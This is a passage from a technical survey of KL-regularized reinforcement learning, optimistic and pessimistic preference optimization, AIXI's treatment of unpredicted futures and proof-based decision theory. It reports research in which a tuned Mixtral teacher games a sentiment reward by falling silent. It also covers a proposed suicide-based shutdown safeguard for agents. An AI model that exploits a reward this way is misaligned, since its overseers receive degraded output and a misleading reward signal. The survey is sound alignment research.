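Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, raise a different objection. A designer may trust the people whose behaviour a reference model imitates, but the KL penalty measures distance from the imitator. Suppose these people never take a certain action, and the imitator gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000 because it can't rule the action out. The imitator is then close to the people, but a tuned model that behaves exactly like the imitator has a KL divergence of zero from it and an infinite divergence from the people, because it sometimes does what they never do.

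Tuning can also make such an action much more common. If the imitator takes an action with probability q, a tuned policy that always takes it has a KL divergence of ln(1/q) nats from the imitator. A limit of 10 nats therefore allows tuning to make an action certain even if the imitator takes it only once in 22,026 times.

Cohen and colleagues prove that this can happen however much data the imitator has. Their idealized imitator averages over all computable hypotheses about the people's behaviour, and halves a hypothesis's initial weight for each extra bit in its program. The proof compares pairs of hypotheses.

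1. Take any hypothesis about how the people behave, and an event E that has never happened.
2. Construct a second hypothesis that makes the same predictions until E happens. After that, it predicts actions that nearly maximize the agent's reward.
3. The second program is longer by some number of bits Δ, which covers a description of E, a description of the reward, a number that sets how close to the maximum the actions must come, and a fixed amount of code.
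4. The second hypothesis therefore starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the first. Until E happens, no observation can change that ratio, because both make the same predictions.
5. When E happens, at least a share 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's total weight lies on hypotheses that predict reward-maximizing behaviour. An agent can follow that behaviour from then on at a total cost of at most Δ bits.

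More training data helps only because more of the simple events have already occurred in it, so the simplest event that is still new takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the length of that event's shortest description grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

The theorem matters most when the limit is large. A limit of 20 nats is about 29 bits, less than four characters of ordinary program text, and Δ is probably much larger than that. But the limit applies to the agent's whole lifetime, so a designer who wants the agent to do much that people wouldn't do has to set a higher limit.

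Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open language model that was close to the state of the art at the time. They trained a copy to play a teacher in a written conversation and rewarded it for how positive the student's replies sounded. The untuned model played the student and also served as the reference. They limited the teacher's KL divergence from the reference to 10 or 20 nats over the whole conversation.

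The teacher agent learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, and silence from the teacher tended to produce silence from the student. The agent used much of its budget on the first few empty turns. After that, the reference model also predicted more silence, so staying silent used almost none of the budget. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more turns. GPT-3.5 compared transcripts and rated the untuned teacher better than the 10-nat agent 85% of the time and better than the 20-nat agent 89% of the time.

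Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 training conversations had a teacher who kept silent like this, but they were guessing about data they had not seen. The experiment also doesn't test whether maximizing reward makes a behaviour simple, because silence was simple for other reasons. The result does show that a limit on the total divergence can permit a lasting change in behaviour. When conversations were longer but the total limit stayed the same, which meant less divergence per word, empty turns were at least as frequent.

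Such a switch would count for far more under a chi-squared limit. If the imitator shows a behaviour once in 22,026 times, making that behaviour certain gives a chi-squared divergence of 22,025, compared with a KL divergence of 10 nats. But chi-squared divergence would still measure distance from the imitator, so a tuned model could copy the imitator's mistakes without increasing it.

Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator as a remedy. It gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible hypothesis gives it. Suppose two hypotheses fit the data equally well, and one gives an action a probability of 1 in 1,000 while the other gives it 0. An imitator that averages them assigns 1 in 2,000, so an agent that takes the action with certainty uses 7.6 nats of its KL budget. The pessimistic imitator assigns 0, so no finite budget allows the action. If the true description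 of the people is among the plausible hypotheses, limiting the agent's KL divergence from this imitator is at least as strict as limiting its divergence from the people themselves. The lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the agent asks a person for help with the remaining probability. Cohen and colleagues had no practical way to compute this imitator. They suggest an ensemble of models as a possible step towards it, but hesitate to recommend one where mistakes could be catastrophic.

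### Optimism when people can judge new responses

A designer who can keep asking people for comparisons can correct the reward model's errors. The simplest way is to collect judgements on the current language model's responses, but a good response that the model rarely gives may then never come up. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) introduces XPO, which adds an optimistic term to DPO so that the model seeks out such responses. The proof that XPO learns efficiently covers problems in which each action has a fixed result, including text generation, where adding a given word to a given text always produces the same longer text.

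Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, use one objective for both defaults. Their method, VPO, applies Kumar and Becker's idea of biasing the fit towards more rewarding models, and it can reverse the bias:

$$\hat r \;=\; \arg\min_{r}\Big\{\ell(r,\mathcal D) \;-\; \text{sign}\cdot\alpha\, J^{*}(r)\Big\}$$

The first term, ℓ, measures how badly a reward function r fits the comparisons D. J*(r) is the highest value of the KL-penalized objective that any policy could reach if r were the true reward, and α sets the strength of the bias. The sign is +1 for online learning, to favour reward functions with high J*(r), and −1 for offline learning, to favour those with low J*(r).

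Suppose three reward functions differ mainly in how they score a kind of response that few people have judged. If α = 1, the lowest total is selected.

| Score for the little-judged responses | Misfit ℓ | J* | Online total (ℓ − J*) | Offline total (ℓ + J*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10.2 | 0.1 | 10.1 | **10.3** |
| Middling | 10.0 | 0.5 | 9.5 | 10.5 |
| High | 10.3 | 0.9 | **9.4** | 11.2 |

A neutral learner chooses the reward function that gives those responses a middling score, because it fits the data best. The optimist chooses the one that scores them high, produces some of them and asks people to judge them. If people dislike them, that function fits the data less well and the optimist drops it. The offline learner chooses the function that scores those responses low, and avoids them.

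Comparisons reveal only differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score for a prompt would raise J* without changing the fit. Cen and colleagues prevent this by requiring the average score to be zero under a fixed calibration policy, π_cal. They can then eliminate the reward function and train the language model directly:

$$\min_{\pi}\;\Big\{-\sum_{i}\log\sigma\!\Big(\beta\log\tfrac{\pi(y^i_+|x^i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^i_+|x^i)}-\beta\log\tfrac{\pi(y^i_-|x^i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^i_-|x^i)}\Big)\;+\;\text{sign}\cdot\alpha\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{cal}}}\!\Big[\log\tfrac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\Big]\Big\}$$

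In each comparison, y₊ is the preferred response and y₋ is the other one. The logistic function σ turns a difference in scores into a probability. The sum is the ordinary DPO objective. The last term pushes the language model away from the calibration policy's typical responses when its sign is +1, and pulls the model towards them when it is −1. XPO has nearly the same form but uses a different calibration policy.

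When scores are linear in known features, Cen and colleagues prove that the online version's regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, and that the offline version's loss shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons if coverage is good. The constants in these bounds can be very large. For example, the online bound contains the factor exp(2C + C/β), where C limits the size of the reward function's parameters. This factor is about 160,000 when C = 1 and β = 0.1. In simulations with ten levers, the optimistic version had slightly more regret than a neutral learner over the first 100 rounds but less in the long run. The pessimistic version consistently beat the neutral learner on fixed datasets.

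Although the two versions differ only in a sign, optimism has stronger theoretical support. An optimist maximizes over both the reward function and the policy, so it can choose them in either order. A pessimist needs the policy that does best against the worst plausible reward function, but the offline objective first fits a reward function and then finds the best policy for it. The two procedures agree if the problem is convex, as it is under Cen and colleagues' assumptions. Huang and colleagues point out that large language models don't satisfy such conditions, and show that without them this kind of objective can lose its single-policy guarantee. The optimistic online version needs no similar condition.

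The optimist still depends on people judging the new responses accurately. If they prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one, every new comparison supports the false score, just as the stuck display on lever C confirmed the optimist's estimate. An offline pessimist can inherit the same mistake from its dataset, but it doesn't seek out new kinds of responses that people might misjudge.

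## How AIXI values futures its models leave unpredicted

The agents described so far lack data, computing power or a correct reward. The idealized agent AIXI has unlimited computing power, and its hypotheses cover every environment a program could describe. It still needs a default value for the probability that some of those hypotheses leave unassigned.

### Programs that stop predicting

AIXI and its environment take turns. The agent chooses an action, and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. Each hypothesis ν is a program that gives probabilities for the next percept e after a history h and an action a. AIXI averages the hypotheses:

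$$\xi(e \mid h,a) \;=\; \sum_{\nu} w_\nu(h)\,\nu(e \mid h,a)$$

AIXI gives each hypothesis an initial weight of 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for it, so ten extra bits divide the weight by 1,024. Each percept then shifts weight towards the hypotheses that gave it a high probability. AIXI takes the action with the highest expected total discounted reward, averaged over the hypotheses by weight.

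*From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes a measure of intelligence that averages an agent's reward over all computable environments, with the same preference for simple ones. AIXI gets the highest possible score by definition, but neither the agent nor the measure is computable. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *On the Computability of AIXI* that no program can even produce a series of guesses that is sure to settle on AIXI's choices. Such a program exists for a version of AIXI that may fall short of the best value by a small fixed margin.

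Admitting only hypotheses that never stop predicting would be simpler, but *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) explains the obstacle with an argument that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. No computable predictor can learn every computable sequence of 0s and 1s. Given any computable predictor, another program can run it and, at each step, output a symbol to which the predictor gave a probability of at most one half. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor never learns it.

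Ray Solomonoff and Leonid Levin, who developed the theory behind AIXI's predictions, avoided this contradiction by including programs that may halt or run forever without further output. An algorithm can list all of these programs, and a weighted average of them belongs to the same class. As a result, the average's probabilities for the next symbol sum to less than 1. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) point out in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* that this happens after every history, and show that on some sequences the missing probability repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to 1.

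### Four values for one action

Suppose AIXI makes a single choice, with possible rewards from 0 to 1. Action S always gives a reward of 0.4. Action H gives a reward of 0.6 with probability 0.5, and the other 0.5 of the probability is missing. The missing half can be treated in at least four ways: as death, with value 0; as the worst possible continuation; as the best possible continuation; or as something to ignore, by rescaling the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. The table gives the value of H under each treatment, first with the original rewards and then with 1 subtracted from every reward, which lowers the value of S to −0.6.

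| Reading of the missing half | H, original rewards | Choice | H, lowered rewards | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death, worth 0 | 0.3 | S | −0.2 | H |
| Worst continuation | 0.3 | S | −0.7 | S |
| Best continuation | 0.8 | H | −0.2 | H |
| Rescaling | 0.6 | H | −0.4 | H |

Subtracting the same amount from every reward shouldn't change a choice between two single rewards, and under three of the readings it doesn't. Under the death reading, the subtraction affects only the half of H that the model predicts, so for each unit subtracted, H loses 0.5 and S loses 1. The preference reverses once the subtraction exceeds 0.2, at which point many of the possible rewards are still positive.

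Whether the death reading is optimistic or pessimistic depends on the reward scale. Its default is always 0, which is the worst possible reward on the original scale and the best on the lowered one. Filling a learner's table of action values with zeros has a similar effect.

### When AIXI avoids death and when it seeks it

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter argue for interpreting the missing probability as the probability of death. If the environment returns no percept, the agent can take no further action, which they find natural to call death. They prove that this is equivalent to a permanent reward of 0 by adding a new percept that has the missing probability and, once it occurs, repeats forever with that reward. Every policy keeps its value because the change adds only zeros to the sum of rewards.

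The next two theorems concern an agent that knows its true environment and has at least one action whose value isn't zero. If all rewards are non-negative, the agent never takes an action that is certain to kill it at once. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. This is because a fatal action is always worth exactly 0, while the best alternative is worth more than 0 in the first case and less than 0 in the second.

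AIXI doesn't know its true environment, and it can't learn from its own death. Suppose it gives equal weight to two hypotheses, one in which every step carries a 10% chance of death and one in which every step is safe. It starts with an estimated risk of 5% per step. After it survives 20 steps, its weight on the dangerous hypothesis has fallen to 11% and its estimated risk to 1.1%. If the dangerous hypothesis is true, the risk is still 10%. Martin and colleagues prove more generally that when the true environment is computable, AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying on the path it follows tends to zero, whatever the true risk.

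AIXI may never correct its beliefs about actions it avoids. Suppose it thinks jumping off a cliff might kill it, and rewards are non-negative. If it never jumps, it gets no evidence about jumping, so it can go on believing in the danger forever, just as the pessimist never corrected its estimate of lever C. With negative rewards, the missing probability would attract the agent instead. It would jump, and if it survived, it would learn that the hypothesis that jumping is fatal was wrong.

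Martin and colleagues suggest that designers could use this dependence on the reward scale as a safeguard. An agent with negative rewards would have a reason to destroy itself once it could, rather than improve itself further. They call the proposal tentative and acknowledge that a suicidal agent would be dangerous too. The safeguard would work only if the missing probability corresponded to the agent's actual destruction.

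There are reasons to doubt that missing probability represents the agent's death. In *AIXI with general utility functions*, a note on his paper with Hutter, Wyeth writes that nobody has sufficiently justified this interpretation. AIXI's programs predict what the agent will observe, and one of them could predict the destruction of the agent's hardware as an endless run of blank observations, which would leave no probability missing. A program can also stop producing output for reasons unrelated to any danger to the agent.

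Sterkenburg raises a related objection to treating the missing probability as the probability that the universe ends. The theory is supposed to be general because sequences of 0s and 1s can encode anything, so they should be able to encode the end of the universe too. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which studies AIXI-like agents that also predict their own actions, assigns the missing probability to an extra symbol outside the usual alphabet. The probabilities then sum to 1, but a designer still has to decide how much value to assign to the extra symbol.

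### The worst continuation

Wyeth and Hutter interpret the missing probability as ignorance about how the history continues. They represent this ignorance with a set of probability distributions, called the core, instead of a single one. The core contains every complete distribution that gives each event at least as much probability as the hypothesis does. For action H, every distribution in the core gives a reward of 0.6 a probability of at least 0.5, but the distributions differ in how they spread the rest over the possible rewards.

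To get one value from this set, they use the Choquet integral, a generalization of the expected value to probabilities that don't add up. For non-negative returns it is

$$\int_0^\infty \nu(\text{return} \ge b)\; db$$

The missing probability counts towards the event "return at least b" only if every possible continuation would return at least b. For H, with possible rewards from 0 to 1, the probability of this event is 0.5 when 0 < b ≤ 0.6 and zero when b is higher, so the area under the curve is 0.3. If the lowest possible reward were 0.2 instead of 0, the probability would be 1 up to b = 0.2 and 0.5 from there to 0.6, and the area would be 0.4. Both results match the worst-case calculation, in which the missing half always gives the lowest possible reward.

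More generally, the Choquet integral of a bounded return equals the lowest expected return under any distribution in the core. An agent that maximizes it therefore follows the maximin rule, which infra-Bayesianism also applies to sets of hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the integral equals AIXI's usual value function when the possible rewards are finite in number, non-negative and include 0. Under those conditions, standard AIXI maximizes its worst-case expected return, although it is not defined in those terms.

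An example from their paper shows that the conditions matter. An agent chooses repeatedly between two actions. Action 1 gives a reward of 1 and carries no risk that the model's predictions will stop. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent takes it, there is a probability of 1/2 that the model predicts nothing further, including that step's reward. The agent multiplies the rewards at successive steps by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always taking action 1 is worth 1. Always taking action 2 is worth 2/3 under the death reading, so an agent that has to pick one of these two policies always takes action 1.

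But 1 and 2 are the only rewards in this example, so the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 at every step, while always taking action 2 has a value of 4/3. An agent that assumes the worst prefers the action that a death-averse agent avoids, because the lowest possible reward is no lower than the safe action's reward. The maximin rule protects an agent only against bad outcomes that its designer has included in the reward scale.

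### Approximating the value from below

Wyeth and Hutter also find a mathematical advantage in the worst-case reading. A quantity is lower semicomputable if a program can produce a sequence of estimates that converge to it without ever decreasing. The probabilities in AIXI's hypotheses are lower semicomputable because running a program for longer can reveal more of its predictions but never retracts any.

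Suppose a computer has so far computed a lower bound of 0.3 on the probability that H yields 0.6, and later raises the bound to the full 0.5. The table shows how the estimated value of H changes.

| Reading | Original rewards | Rewards lowered by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Worst continuation | 0.18, then 0.30 | −0.82, then −0.70 |
| Death, worth 0 | 0.18, then 0.30 | −0.12, then −0.20 |

If the unpredicted part counts as the worst outcome, each new prediction replaces that outcome with something at least as good, so the estimated value never falls. If it counts as death, with value 0, and rewards are negative, a new prediction replaces 0 with something worse, so early estimates can be too high. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the worst-case value is lower semicomputable whenever the agent's utility function is non-negative, continuous and lower semicomputable. The same holds for the value of the best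 policy. They also show that the standard value function is generally not lower semicomputable when rewards can be negative.

The practical gain is small. As the paper notes, the existing result on approximating AIXI needs only estimates that converge, whether or not they rise steadily. After updating on new observations, the probabilities themselves can often no longer be approximated by steadily rising estimates. A value that is easier to approximate is also not necessarily a better guide to what happens when a model stops making predictions.

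An advantage of the death reading is that a designer can assign any utility to a history that ends, instead of accepting a default of 0. In the example with H, setting the utility of death to −1 when lowering the rewards by 1 would restore the original preference for S. Wyeth and Hutter prove that an optimal policy still exists under this more general reading if the utility function is continuous, but their worst-case integral can't represent every such utility.

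### Ignoring the silent programs

Solomonoff himself preferred to rescale. If M(x) is the weighted average's probability that the sequence begins with x, the rescaled probability that the next symbol is b is

$$M_{\text{norm}}(b \mid x) \;=\; \frac{M(xb)}{M(x0) + M(x1)}$$

This keeps the ratio between the predictions for 0 and 1, and removes the missing part. Lattimore and colleagues found that rescaling improves prediction when every second symbol repeats the one before it and the others are arbitrary. Similarly, a classifier has to predict the label of each image but not which image comes next. They prove that the rescaled probability of the correct symbol tends to 1 at the predictable positions. Without rescaling, there are sequences on which this probability does not converge to 1, though it stays above some positive constant. They note that the original average can still be used to make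 the same predictions.

This result applies to a predictor whose choices don't affect the sequence. For an agent that acts, rescaling has a serious drawback. Suppose the model predicts that H gives a reward of 0.6 with probability 0.01 and leaves the other 0.99 of the probability unassigned. Rescaling still values H at 0.6, so the agent prefers it to S, which gives 0.4 for certain. Assuming the worst and best continuations instead gives H values of 0.006 and 0.996, and the wide gap between them at least shows how little the model has predicted.

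There is also more than one way to rescale. Suppose AIXI gives equal weight to two hypotheses about H. The first predicts a certain reward of 0.6, while the second predicts a reward of 0 with probability 0.1 and leaves the rest missing. Averaging the hypotheses and then rescaling gives H a value of about 0.55, because the second hypothesis contributes little of the predicted probability. Rescaling each hypothesis before averaging gives 0.3. AIXI would therefore choose H over S under the first method but not under the second. Wyeth and Hutter say there doesn't seem to be a canonical way to redistribute the missing probability.

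Sterkenburg questions whether a theory should have missing probability at all. He regards it mainly as a formal device that allows a universal hypothesis class while preserving a weak form of computability. But the resulting predictor is still incomputable. If that is acceptable, he argues, one could instead average over the computable hypotheses that never stop predicting. No algorithm can list these hypotheses, but their average is a probability distribution with nothing missing, and it still learns every computable pattern.

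### Does ignorance justify pessimism?

Wyeth and Hutter write that reading the missing probability as ignorance doesn't inherently justify pessimism, and that a philosophically justified form of rescaling may be a better goal. In his note, Wyeth calls the paper one line of evidence that could support pessimism as a natural response to ignorance, and says its implications need further study.

One reply to this doubt is that AIXI, as an optimizer, gets unusually good results by predicting what its actions will do and choosing accordingly. When it can't predict an action's effects, it can't steer them, so the outcome will be about as good as one nobody chose. That is likely to be much worse than what the agent achieves elsewhere, so some pessimism is reasonable.

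The argument supports a low default, but not necessarily the lowest. If the missing half of H is worth d on average, then H is worth 0.3 + 0.5d, which is more than S whenever d is above 0.2. An agent that expects unsteered outcomes to be worth 0.1 should therefore choose S, and one that expects 0.3 should choose H. The worst-case rule sets d at 0 regardless of which estimate is closer to the truth.

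The reply also assumes that no other agent is influencing the unpredicted outcomes. A helpful operator might make them better than average, while an opponent could make it right to plan for the worst case. The agent's ignorance also may not last. If the agent keeps receiving percepts after one hypothesis stops making predictions, it can use the hypotheses that still make them, and it may recover some control.

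For any history with a short description, AIXI already considers a fairly short program that behaves normally until that history occurs and then gives the lowest possible reward forever, so AIXI must give that continuation some weight. But an equally short program can give the highest possible reward from the same point on. If both extremes deserve weight, the result is closer to Hurwicz's compromise between the best and worst cases than to pure pessimism. How much weight each gets depends on the programming language that defines simplicity, and an adversarially chosen language can make AIXI too pessimistic to explore at all.

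## Agents that prove they will not take an action

AIXI's models can run out of predictions about the world. But even an agent with a complete and correct model can be unable to value an action if the model implies that the agent won't take it. Conditioning on the action then gives 0/0, as it did for lever C. An agent that reasons by proof gets an answer, but it can be absurd.

### The five and the ten

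An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it wants as much money as possible. It has the source code of two programs, one that computes its own choice and one that computes its payoff. The payoff program returns the value of the bill the agent takes. Under Demski and Garrabrant's rule, the agent spends a long time searching for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the 5, I get x, and if I take the 10, I get y". If it proves one in which x is greater than y, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10.

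The rule can go wrong even though the only sensible values are x = 5 and y = 10. In formal logic, "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false, whatever Q is. Logicians call such a statement vacuously true. So if the agent isn't going to take the 10, "if I take the 10, I get 0" is true, and so is "if I take the 10, I get a million". Such a statement is a spurious counterfactual if the agent treats it as a prediction of what would happen.

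Löb's theorem, from 1955, shows how the agent can come to prove one. It applies to formal systems such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, which can also express statements about programs and proofs. Suppose such a system can prove that *if* it has a proof of a certain statement, the statement is true. Then, by the theorem, it can prove the statement itself. The system can therefore prove this kind of conditional only for statements it can also prove outright. For the statement 0 = 1, proving the conditional would amount to proving that the system is consistent, and Gödel showed that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

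Now let P be the statement "if the agent takes the 5, it gets 5, and if it takes the 10, it gets 0".

1. Suppose P is provable.
2. Then a long enough search finds a proof with x greater than y, and the agent takes the 5.
3. The agent gets 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. It doesn't take the 10, so the second half of P is vacuously true.
5. So if P is provable, P is true. The argument so far uses only the code of the two programs, so the formal system can prove this too.
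6. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.
7. The agent finds a proof and takes the 5.

Everything the agent has proved is true. The pessimist that never pulled lever C had a wrong estimate, which a few pulls would have corrected. Here the agent's choice makes the statement true, so thinking for longer doesn't help.

The rule treats the two bills differently, since only a proof can lead the agent to take the 5. Demski and Garrabrant also consider a more even-handed agent that searches for proofs about payoffs, starting with the shortest, and takes the better action. It takes the 10, because the genuine proofs are very short. But *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), which credits Benja Fallenstein with first pointing out the problem, explains how that can change. Suppose the payoff program runs a long computation before it pays out the 10. A genuine proof has to follow that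 computation, so it is long too. The spurious proof stays short, because it only has to show that the agent takes the 5. An agent that starts with the shortest proofs may then take the 5.

### The chicken rule

A programmer could avoid all this by treating the action as an input from outside the world, so that the agent never reasons about its own code. But some problems seem to call for such reasoning. In Newcomb's problem, one box always holds $1,000, and a second box holds $1,000,000 if a predictor expects the agent to take only that box. Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, writes this as a program that runs the agent's code twice, once for the prediction and once for the choice. An agent that treats the prediction as fixed takes both boxes and gets $1,000. An agent that works out everything that follows from its code's output can take the second box alone and get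 $1,000,000. (UDT is updateless decision theory, which was developed for problems of this kind.)

Slepnev's agent has an oracle, an idealized device that tells it whether any given statement is provable. It follows three steps:

1. If it is provable that the agent does not take some action, take that action at once.
2. Otherwise, for each action, find a payoff that provably follows from taking it.
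3. Take the action with the highest payoff.

The first step is the chicken rule, which Vladimir Nesov devised. It is named for the idea that the agent is playing chicken with the universe.

The agent takes the 10 if its formal system proves that it won't. If the system is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true, there can be no such proof. The agent would respond to the proof by taking the 10, which would make the proved statement false. An agent with a sound system therefore never has to act on this rule.

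This also gets rid of the spurious counterfactuals. The system can prove from the payoff program's code alone that taking the 10 pays 10. If it could also prove that taking the 10 pays 0, it could prove that the agent doesn't take the 10, and no proof of that exists. Each action therefore has only one provable payoff, the correct one.

### Trying the highest payoff first

Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, asked whether an agent needs anything like the chicken rule. His agent also has an oracle. For each action, the agent goes down an ordered list of possible payoffs, uses the oracle to check whether it is provable that the action leads to that payoff, and records the first payoff for which it is. It then takes the action with the highest recorded payoff. The agent knows its own search order, each payoff depends only on which action the agent takes, and the true payoff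 of each action is provable.

For any action, the agent can record only the true payoff or the first payoff it tests. If it records a payoff other than the true one, then two different payoffs are provable for that action, so the agent provably doesn't take it. Every statement about what happens if the agent takes the action is then vacuously provable, including that it yields the first payoff tested, so the agent records that payoff.

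The first payoff tested therefore acts as a default value for actions the agent can prove it won't take. The table shows the effect of this default when the possible payoffs are the whole numbers from 0 to 10 and the agent breaks ties in favor of the ten.

| First payoff tested for the five | First payoff tested for the ten | The agent takes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | the five |
| 10 | 0 | the five |
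| 0 | 0 | the ten |
| 10 | 5 | the ten |
| 10 | 10 | the ten |

In the first row, suppose there is a proof that the agent won't take the ten. The agent then records 0 for the ten and 5 for the five, so it takes the five. This shows that if such a proof exists, the agent won't take the ten, and by Löb's theorem the proof does exist. In the last row, the agent records 10 for the ten whether or not there is such a proof. If it took the five, a sound system could not have proved that it wouldn't, so it would have recorded the five's true payoff of 5. Since 5 is less than 10, the agent must take the ten.

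Benson-Tilsen's theorem covers any finite number of actions. Let u be an action's true payoff and f the first payoff the agent tests for it. Leaving ties aside, a worse action beats a better one when

$$u_{\text{worse}} > f_{\text{better}} \quad\text{and}\quad f_{\text{worse}} > f_{\text{better}}$$

The agent in the fourth row avoids this failure because the five's payoff is not higher than 5. If the smaller bill were worth $8, both conditions would hold and the agent would take the $8 instead of the $10. An agent that tests the highest possible payoff first for every action never meets the first condition. Benson-Tilsen proves that this is the only search order that guarantees the best result for every assignment of payoffs, apart from an equivalent version that starts with a made-up value higher than any real payoff. With any other order, the agent will never take the action with the lowest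 first-tested payoff, however much it pays, if some other action's true payoff is higher than that first-tested payoff.

Testing the highest payoff first has the same effect as the chicken rule, because an action the agent could prove it won't take gets the best value available. Unlike R-max, Benson-Tilsen's agent can know the true payoffs without trying anything, because its optimistic default only blocks harmful proofs about itself. (Worst-case reasoners can use infinite reward in a similar way.)

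The default protects an agent only when it reasons about its own choice. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) describe a procedure that searches from the best outcome down and returns the first action that provably leads to the outcome it is testing. They apply it to another program, which always chooses Low. High is worth 3, Medium 2 and Low 1. The program provably doesn't choose Medium, so "if it chooses Medium, it gets 3" is vacuously provable. If the procedure checks Medium before High, it reports Medium as the best action. This proof can exist because the program never responds to it by choosing Medium.

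### What the agent gives up

The explicit chicken rule leaves an agent unable to prove what it will do, even if it has unlimited computing power and a full description of itself. Benson-Tilsen finds this unappealing because the agent seems to sabotage its self-knowledge. He also doubts whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the rule. He regards his theorem as slight evidence that the sabotage may be unavoidable for agents that know every logical consequence of their beliefs.

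The implicit version is slightly less severe. In the last row of the table, the agent can prove that it will take the ten, because no payoff is higher and the ten wins ties. "If I take the five, I get 10" is then vacuously provable, but this is harmless because the agent takes the ten anyway. If a payoff of 20 were possible and the agent tested it first, no such proof could exist.

The problem is more serious when an action's payoff depends on what is provable about the agent. Logicians call this a modal decision problem, after the modal logic used to reason about provability. Suppose one bill always pays 5, and a risky bill pays 10 unless it is provable that the agent won't take it, in which case it pays 0. An agent that simply takes the risky bill gets 10, because a sound system can't have proved that it wouldn't, but an agent that searches for proofs in order from the highest payoff to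 the lowest takes the bill that pays 5.

The reason is another use of Löb's theorem. Suppose it is provable that taking the risky bill pays 0, and suppose the agent takes it anyway. Its code lets it do so only after finding a proof that the bill pays 10 or 5, since otherwise the search would have ended with the safe bill. But then two different payoffs are provable for the risky bill, so it is provable that the agent won't take it, and it pays 0. So if it is provable that taking the risky bill pays 0, then taking it does pay 0. By Löb's theorem, it is provable that taking the risky bill pays 0, and the agent does not take the bill.

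Playing chicken, openly or through the search order, ensures that the agent's axioms never rule out a bad action unless the agent is sure of the best possible payoff. But for an action the agent won't take, the axioms may allow only scenarios in which there is a proof that it won't take the action and it does so anyway. The agent then judges the action by what would happen if its logic had failed. This does no harm in the original five-and-ten problem, because a bill is worth the same whatever the agent's reason for taking it, but in the modal problem the payoff depends on that reason.

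The agent also gets no warning, since it finds exactly one provable payoff for each action, just as it would if it fully understood the problem. Benson-Tilsen's guarantee doesn't apply, because the risky bill's true payoff of 10 is not provable. A stronger formal system would solve this problem, but someone could then write an equivalent problem for that system.

### The Troll Bridge

*Troll Bridge*, in which Demski presents results by Sam Eisenstat, turns a similar problem into a story. An agent can cross a bridge and gain 10, or stay where it is and get 0. If the agent crosses for a bad reason, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent loses 10. In the version for agents that use proofs, crossing counts as being for a bad reason if the agent's formal system is inconsistent.

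The agent looks for provable payoffs and takes the action with the highest one. It reasons as follows:

1. Suppose it is provable that crossing pays −10, and suppose the agent crosses.
2. Its code lets it cross only if it has also proved that crossing pays 10 or 0.
3. With contradictory proofs about an action it takes, its formal system is inconsistent.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and crossing pays −10.
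5. So if it is provable that crossing pays −10, crossing does pay −10. By Löb's theorem, this is provable, and the agent stays put.

Demski objects to the agent's certainty that crossing would destroy the bridge, not to its choice. The agent can't prove that its system is consistent, so it can't prove that the bridge is safe, but he thinks this should make it unsure at most.

One reader replied that the reasoning is sane, because an agent that had proved it was safe to cross would have proved its own consistency, and only an inconsistent system can do that. Demski answers by comparing the agent to a chess player, who shouldn't work out what a move would lead to by first assuming that only a mad player would make it. Otherwise the player might avoid the move only because it looks mad, when it looks mad only because the player avoids it.

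*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* first presented the example, without the troll, to challenge the idea that proof length could separate genuine counterfactuals from spurious ones. A chicken rule protects an agent from the much more common spurious proofs of the five-and-ten kind, but an agent with the rule can fail on the Troll Bridge.

### From proofs to probabilities

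An agent that uses probabilities can weigh a small risk against a large gain, so we might expect it to cross. If it thinks there is a 1% chance that the troll will blow up the bridge, crossing has an expected value of 9.8, but the difficulty is in how the agent arrives at that 1%.

The natural probabilistic version of the chicken rule is to take any action that has a probability of zero. In the probabilistic Troll Bridge, the agent follows this rule and otherwise maximizes expected value, and the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of the rule. The agent is certain of anything it can prove. Suppose the agent can prove that crossing yields −10. It then expects −10 from crossing and 0 from staying, so it would cross only because of the rule, and the troll would blow up the bridge. By Löb's theorem, the agent can again prove that crossing yields −10.

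The size of the loss hardly matters. This agent refuses to cross even if the explosion would cost only 0.000001, whereas an agent that weighed the odds would cross unless it was more than 99.99999% sure of an explosion. Demski argues that an agent that doesn't know every logical consequence of its beliefs can also end up refusing, as long as it believes the proofs it finds and eventually finds this one. He describes an agent based on logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and revising them over time. It might cross safely many times, gaining 10 each time, then discover the proof and never cross again. *Passing troll bridge* reports that a version that becomes certain of a statement as soon as someone proves it probably fails, and that the original version has a loophole that appears to allow failure too.

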